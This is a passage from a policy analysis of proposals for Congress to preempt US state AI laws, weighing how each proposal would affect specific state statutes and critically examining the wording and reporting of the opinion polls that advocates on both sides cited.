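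A court would probably have resisted that conclusion, because it leaves the exception for general law protecting almost nothing. Frazier and Thierer also expected judges to resolve unclear wording in the states' favor, under a presumption that Congress does not displace state law unless it clearly says so. They acknowledged that lawyers dispute whether the presumption applies when a statute expressly preempts state law, as this one did.

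Brody's second objection is harder to answer. The exception protected a general law only if it treated AI the same as non-AI systems with comparable functions, and some uses of software have no such counterpart. He gave the example of a ban on landlords using software to raise rents unfairly. Frazier and Thierer themselves expected litigation over "comparable functions," and a law that followed one of their own suggestions could have been blocked too. They advised a state worried about AI discrimination in lending to strengthen its rules for "all automated decision-making systems" instead, but the moratorium covered automated decision systems by name.

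In the letters, the signers also gave a different answer to Chilson, writing that in many cases preemption would make it "virtually impossible" to learn enough about an AI system to enforce general law. A job applicant whom an algorithm rejects because of her race has a claim under ordinary discrimination law, but she may never find out that the employer used an algorithm. Both Illinois hiring laws require employers to tell her. If states could not enforce that duty, she could still sue but might not know she had grounds to.

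The argument is strongest for hidden decisions of this kind, in hiring, lending or insurance, and much weaker where the harm is visible. Adam Raine's parents did not need a disclosure law to find his conversations with ChatGPT, and once a case is under way, plaintiffs can demand documents from the company and attorneys general can issue subpoenas. The signers cited no case in which general law had failed because investigators could not inspect an AI system.

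The groups' examples of enforcement also weaken their argument. Most of the state guidance they cited explains how existing state law applies to AI, and the moratorium was meant to spare that kind of law. The groups had good grounds for warning that the moratorium would make some general laws harder to enforce, but much less basis for saying that companies would escape accountability altogether.

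### Four laws under three proposals

The effect of a preemption clause on a state law depends heavily on how Congress words the clause. The table applies three proposals to four state laws. Two are from California, which has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). SB 243 requires companion chatbot operators to disclose that the chatbot is not human and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, with extra protections for minors. SB 53 is the safety law for developers of the most advanced models. The other two are Colorado's AI Act and Utah's H.B. 238, which extends the state's definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

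The first proposal is the House moratorium. The second is the legislation that the White House, in the December executive order, told two presidential advisers to draft. The White House called for preempting state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, but told the advisers not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or state governments' own use of AI.

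The third is Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill of June 2026. Roll Call (2026) reported that the 269-page bill would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. According to Broadband Breakfast (2026), states could still regulate how people use AI systems, but not how companies build them.

| State law | House moratorium (May 2025) | Executive order's recommendation (December 2025) | Obernolte-Trahan draft (June 2026) | Present status |
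|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, companion chatbots | Blocked | Rules for minors spared, rules for adults at risk | Probably spared | Took effect January 2026 |
| California SB 53, frontier models | Blocked | At risk | Probably blocked | Took effect January 2026 |
| Colorado AI Act | Blocked | Probably blocked | Developers' duties blocked, other businesses' duties spared | Replaced May 2026 |
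| Utah H.B. 238, AI-generated child abuse images | Spared | Spared | Probably spared | Enacted |

SB 53 is at risk in every column because it regulates the companies that build the largest models and is not specifically about children. The order does not mention it, so whether it survived under the second proposal would depend on whether Congress considered its reporting duties too burdensome. The order criticizes Colorado's law by name, claiming that it may force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

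SB 243 most closely matches the November letter's warning about chatbots. The House moratorium had no exception for child safety and would have blocked the law. The order's child-safety exception would protect only part of it, because the law also covers adults. The exception also applies only to the legislation the advisers were to propose, so it does not stop the Justice Department's task force from challenging a state child-safety law in court.

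Utah's law would have survived the House version only because it is a criminal law. Alvarez warned that the Senate version could have preempted it. Cantwell wrote that even under the House version, victims of sexually explicit deepfakes would have lost state laws that let them sue, although prosecutors could still have brought criminal charges.

Trahan's office said the June draft would also have blocked California's training-data law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). That law was one of the six Haykel had rated likely to fall.

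Colorado's legislature replaced the state's AI law, the most frequently cited example, before its main duties took effect. No court had yet ruled on challenges to the law from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and it never faced a federal preemption statute. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which relies mainly on notices to consumers, on 14 May 2026. EPIC, a privacy group that signed the November letter, complained that the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

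### Where preemption stands in December 2026

Congress has still not passed a law preempting state AI laws, but the administration has kept pursuing preemption by other means. In March 2026 it published the recommendations that the executive order had called for, as the National Governors Association's *In Summary* describes. In July the FTC sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's to the extent the two conflict.

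EPIC has opposed each step. It called the March framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems" and told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. Its director, Alan Butler, argues that the president also lacks this authority. No court had settled the FTC's theory by late November.

The June draft drew opposition from industry as well as from civil-society and labor groups, the Washington Examiner reported. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter." The draft also put Trahan in an awkward position because she had attacked the NDAA rider at a House hearing in November 2025, telling Republicans to "say in public what you are pushing in private," according to Common Dreams. Her own proposal was public and included federal duties for the largest developers, but Roll Call reported that its preemption clause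 had already brought her significant pushback.

The leading bill is now Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable law, protections for minors, and rules for the businesses and people who use AI. Of the four laws in the table, SB 53 would be the most exposed, though the word "new" could be read to spare existing duties. California's training-data law might survive because it does not clearly fit any of the three areas.

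On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a summary that called for a federal floor instead. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves its prospects. A floor would meet the groups' main objection only if there is a workable way to tell which state laws are "more protective" than the federal one. SB 53 and a federal law could each be stricter on different points, and Broadband Breakfast asked who would decide between them and whether the answer would satisfy EPIC.

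It is unclear whether the next defense bill will carry a preemption clause. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the 2027 NDAA and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In mid-November Tiahrt was still urging Congress to pass the bill without additions that could harm the AI chip industry (2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). Broadband Breakfast's late-November account of the main attempts to override state laws does not include the defense bill, but the 2025 rider surfaced only during the final negotiations.

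## The polls each side cited

Demand Progress and the other signers of the November letter cited one survey as evidence of public support. Demand Progress wrote that 80 percent of Americans want to keep rules "for AI and data security." The figure comes from a Gallup poll conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on US technological competitiveness. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Nine percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules, and 11 percent were unsure.

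Gallup's question asked people to choose between rules and speed and did not concern state law, so a voter who wanted only strict federal rules would have given the same answer as one who wanted each state to decide. Vigers and Lall report support for rules written by the US government (54 percent), by companies acting together (53 percent) and by each company for itself (16 percent), but give no figure for the states. Supporters of a single national standard could have cited the same 80 percent. The signers also left out the trade-off with speed, though including it would have made the result more impressive.

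Public Citizen (2026) dates the Gallup poll to September 2025 in a memo that reuses the figure, but Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals*, which relies on automated source checks, puts the interviews between 25 April and 5 May. If that is right, Gallup finished the interviews before the House passed the spring moratorium and more than six months before anyone proposed the rider.

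### Polls that asked about blocking state laws

Better evidence was available from Common Sense Media, one of the signers, which had commissioned the firm Echelon Insights to ask 1,022 voters about the spring moratorium. The group reported in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), published on 29 May, that 59 percent opposed putting a ten-year block on state AI regulation into the budget bill. Republicans opposed it by 50 to 31 percent.

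The same voters gave a much more lopsided answer to a slanted question, with 81 percent agreeing that AI brings risks and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade." Mahoning Matters reported that 81 percent also agreed that Congress should not ban state laws protecting children's safety and privacy online. A more useful question let people choose both levels of government, and 73 percent wanted the states and the federal government to regulate AI.

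The Institute for Family Studies, the conservative group that published the child-safety letter to Trump, had YouGov poll voters about the rider itself. YouGov asked whether they supported Congress adding to "a military spending bill" a provision that would "block states from regulating artificial intelligence." Of those polled, 57 percent opposed this, 19 percent supported it and 24 percent were unsure. The institute announced the results on 21 November, four days after Scalise's remark. It did not publish the sample size, and *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) offers the full methodology only on request.

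According to the highlights above the article, "majorities across parties" rejected the idea. That is wrong for Trump voters, of whom 43 percent opposed the rider, 25 percent supported it and 32 percent were unsure. Harris voters opposed it by 70 to 14 percent.

An earlier poll suggests that mentioning the defense bill in the November question had little effect on the answers, although a respondent could have objected to the rider as a tactic without minding preemption. On 18 June YouGov asked 763 people who voted in 2024 about "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years," without naming a bill. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* reported that 55 percent were opposed, 18 percent in favor and 27 percent unsure, almost the same as in November.

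The institute also cites a September poll as evidence against preemption, but this evidence is much weaker. According to the institute, pollsters asked voters whether Congress should prioritize making chatbots safer for children or advancing and subsidizing the AI industry, with preemption as an example of the second option. Voters chose child safety by nine to one. Someone who favored preemption but cared more about child safety, or disliked subsidies, would also have chosen child safety.

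### Demand Progress' poll and its "Independent" voters

Demand Progress commissioned its own poll after sending the November letter. Tavern Research surveyed 2,257 likely voters online on 24 and 25 November, with a margin of error of 2.4 points. The firm told them that a bill in Congress would prevent states from passing their own AI laws and asked which view was closer to theirs. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports that 52 percent thought states should be allowed to make such laws, 35 percent thought they should not, and 12 percent were unsure. Republicans favored allowing state laws by 47 to 41 percent.

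Later in the survey, Tavern described the rider as a Republican plan that Democrats opposed, and gave each party's argument. The Democratic argument was that the NDAA is essential legislation and should not carry unrelated and unpopular provisions. The Republican argument was that progress in AI is essential to national security and that the policy would increase innovation and growth. Voters as a whole still preferred the Democratic argument, by 48 to 30 percent, but Republicans now favored their own party's, by 44 to 32 percent. Party loyalty probably explains part of the change, but Tavern had also introduced national security and economic growth, so the result does not show how much of the change came from the party labels and how much from the arguments.

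Tavern also found that respondents preferred a minimum federal standard that states could exceed over a single national standard that they could not, by 53 to 34 percent. Republicans preferred the single standard, by 46 to 38 percent. The next question asked whether a federal standard with transparency requirements for major AI companies would make it sensible to stop states from regulating. Republicans said by 44 to 40 percent that states should still be free to add rules, so many of them evidently had no settled view.

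The sample had shrunk by then. Tavern reports 1,842 answers to the question with party labels and 1,529, about two-thirds of the original sample, to the one about a floor. If the people who stopped answering differed from those who continued, the later results are less representative than the margin of error suggests.

Demand Progress' press release, *Poll* (2025), reports that 70 percent of Democratic voters and 79 percent of Independent voters wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to oppose the bill. The second figure is a more serious problem, because Tavern put that question only to the 747 respondents who called themselves Democrats. The release's "Independent voters" had therefore told the pollster they were Democrats. The toplines still have a column for independents, presumably because Tavern sorted voters into columns by some other measure, such as registration.

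They were also few, as the rounded percentages imply that they made up about a tenth of those asked, or roughly 75 people. The same error affects three other figures in the release: that 68 percent of independents would be less likely to support a Democratic member who backed the bill, that 67 percent would think less of Jeffries and Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer for supporting it, and that 62 percent wanted the two to work hard to block it. Before all these questions, Tavern had also told respondents that the bill came mainly from Trump and some Republicans. The question about state laws, which went to the full sample, did measure independents' views fairly, and they sided with the states by 54 to 34 percent.

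### TechNet's poll for a single national policy

TechNet, a network of technology executives that favors one national policy, commissioned Morning Consult to survey 1,978 registered voters online from 22 to 24 November. In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 71 percent preferred "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" and 29 percent preferred "50 individual states mandating their own development policies." Morning Consult told voters to choose "even if neither is exactly right" and did not let them choose both or say they did not know.

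Morning Consult then gave voters a series of statements, nearly all favorable to a national policy. It told them more than once that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills, and asked them about startups struggling with 50 sets of rules and adversaries exploiting security gaps. One sentence presented the opposing view that federal regulation is too slow and states should lead. When the firm offered the original choice again, support for the national policy rose to 75 percent. TechNet put the 75 percent figure at the top of its findings.

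The statements added only four points, so they explain little of the result. Before giving their first answer, voters had already considered China's progress and whether a national standard would keep the United States competitive, so that answer was not neutral either. The choice voters were offered probably mattered most, because "50 individual states mandating" sounds burdensome even to someone who would like their own state to have a chatbot law.

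In the same survey, 70 percent also agreed that national standards are vital for complying with the rules in different states but can leave each state free to deal with its own residents' concerns. Many of the voters who chose a national policy may therefore not have wanted to stop the states from acting. TechNet left this result out of its summary.

The summary also changes the meaning of another question. TechNet (2025) announced that 68 percent of voters agreed that state and local authorities "should not set security standards when it comes to AI," but Morning Consult had asked about "national security standards." Few people would expect a city or state to set those, whatever they think of state laws on hiring or chatbots. The poll statement also said that local authorities may lack the knowledge to find security vulnerabilities, so voters had to accept or reject both claims together.

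TechNet went further in its headline, saying that Americans overwhelmingly prefer Congress, not individual states, to lead on AI policy. Morning Consult had asked respondents whether the decision should come from Congress, the president or someone else, "regardless of whether or not" they preferred a national policy or state ones. It did not offer the states as an answer. Forty-nine percent chose Congress, which is not an overwhelming preference. Seventeen percent chose the president and 14 percent someone else.

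### Polls with no sponsor in the dispute

On 26 November YouGov asked 14,928 adults in its own daily poll whether they would support or oppose "the federal government blocking states from passing their own laws regulating AI." The answers in YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states* (2025) were 14, 20, 17, 19 and 30 percent. In a policy survey from the same week, YouGov (2025) listed the answers from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose," followed by "not sure." If the daily poll followed that order, 34 percent supported blocking the states, 36 percent opposed it and 30 percent were unsure. Reversing support and opposition would still leave a nearly even split.

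Fox News surveyed 1,001 registered voters from 12 to 15 December, just after Trump signed the executive order. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 28 percent thought the technology industry should oversee AI, while 26 percent chose state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. About one in ten thought nobody should regulate it. More voters chose Congress or the president than chose the states, but no single option had the support of a third of voters.

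Between 17 February and 20 March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked more directly whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI. In the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 percent of 1,330 adults chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states, and 33 percent were unsure. The center's article *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports the 52 percent but not the share who were unsure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose the federal government, by 57 to 47 percent, although Democratic leaders had opposed the rider.

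### Why the results differ

The table groups the main results by whether they favor the states or a national policy. The pollsters offered different choices, so the figures in each column are not exactly comparable across rows.

| Poll | Choice | State side | National side | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | Oppose or support blocking states for ten years | 55% | 18% | 27% |
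| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Oppose or support blocking states through a military spending bill | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Allow or forbid state AI laws | 52% | 35% | 12% |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Federal floor or single national standard | 53% | 34% | 13% |
| YouGov, November 2025 (likely answer order) | Oppose or support blocking state AI laws | 36% | 34% | 30% |
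| TechNet, November 2025 (first time asked) | 50 state policies or one national policy | 29% | 71% | Not offered |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | States or federal government to lead | 15% | 52% | 33% |

Much of the difference comes from what voters thought would replace state laws. The institute asked about blocking state AI laws and mentioned no federal replacement, as in a plain moratorium. TechNet offered a national policy but did not say how strict it would be. A voter who wants a strong federal law could consistently oppose the moratorium and choose the national policy. Annenberg asked only who should lead, and someone who wants the federal government to lead may still want states to fill the gaps.

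The polls also differed in how they treated unsure voters. Morning Consult's format made them pick a side, and most people without a firm opinion may have picked the option that sounded simpler. If the institute had excluded its unsure respondents from the November result, it could have reported that 75 percent of the rest opposed preemption, the same share that TechNet reported for a single national policy.

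Neither explanation accounts for the gap between the two YouGov polls in November. The questions were similar and were asked only days apart, yet the institute found opponents ahead by 38 points and YouGov's daily poll showed almost no difference. Sampling error is tiny in a poll of nearly 15,000 people. The daily poll included adults who do not vote, but that cannot plausibly explain the gap either. About three-fifths of adults voted in 2024. If those voters shared the views of the institute's respondents, more than half of nonvoters would have had to support blocking the states, and fewer than one in ten to oppose it, to produce the daily poll's result.

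The mention of a military bill may be a cause, though the June result makes that less likely. Earlier questions in the institute's survey could also have influenced the answers. Until someone tests each wording on a random half of the same sample, the three-to-one margin is best treated as the high end of the estimates of opposition.

### What the polls agree on

The polls agree much more closely that AI needs rules. In the Demand Progress survey, 68 percent worried that the government would not regulate AI enough and 21 percent that it would regulate it too much. The same voters split 44 to 45 percent on the equivalent question about business, so their answers on AI do not just reflect a general preference for regulation. Republicans worried by 61 to 25 percent that the government would regulate business too much, but by 62 to 24 percent that it would regulate AI too little.

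Polls from 2026 also showed support for more regulation. In Annenberg's survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 percent said it had done too much. YouGov (2026) found that 75 percent of adults wanted more regulation of AI in early April, including 48 percent who wanted much more. On the same question a year earlier, 73 percent wanted more, but only 38 percent wanted much more.

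Most voters also seem to want a federal role without excluding the states. That is the most natural reading of the 73 percent who wanted both levels of government to regulate in May 2025, the majority for a floor in the Demand Progress poll, and the 70 percent in TechNet's poll who thought national standards could leave room for state action. In a May 2026 Fox News poll that let voters rate each body separately, 54 percent of 1,002 registered voters gave a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation to the technology industry, 51 percent gave that much to the federal government, and 39 percent to the states (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

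### Whether preemption would cost candidates votes

Advocates also used polls to warn politicians that supporting preemption would lose them votes. In the Demand Progress survey, 46 percent of voters said they would be less likely to vote for a member of Congress who backed a bill blocking state AI laws, and 30 percent said they would be more likely. Such answers are poor predictors of how people vote, because a voter who dislikes a policy may still choose a candidate who supports it for other reasons.

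Toscano and Stone (2026) tested the question with an experiment in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies. They surveyed almost 6,200 people, nationally and in six states, and asked each about a candidate with a randomly assigned party and position on AI. Random assignment let them compare the effects of different positions, though only for hypothetical candidates. Nationally, voters who leaned Republican were close to neutral about candidates who supported preemption. In the 17 states where Trump had done best, these voters turned against Republican candidates who supported it, while in blue states they favored such candidates.

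This result is more mixed than the report's claim that "there are absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners for elected officials." The national survey also found that 62 percent of voters wanted states to be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home. That question concerns how people use AI, so it gives little evidence of voters' views on laws such as California's SB 53, which apply to the companies that build it.

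By spring 2026 the polling had become more local. Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports PPP surveys of 866 likely voters in Obernolte's California district and 637 in Trahan's Massachusetts district. In Obernolte's district, 56 percent opposed weakening state laws on catastrophic AI risk, and 43 percent said they would be less likely to support a candidate who favored doing so. In Trahan's district, the figures were 63 and 58 percent. PPP interviewed voters in mid-May, before the two members' draft bill appeared in June. Few people favor "weakening" a safety law, and Obernolte and Trahan would dispute that a national standard does so.
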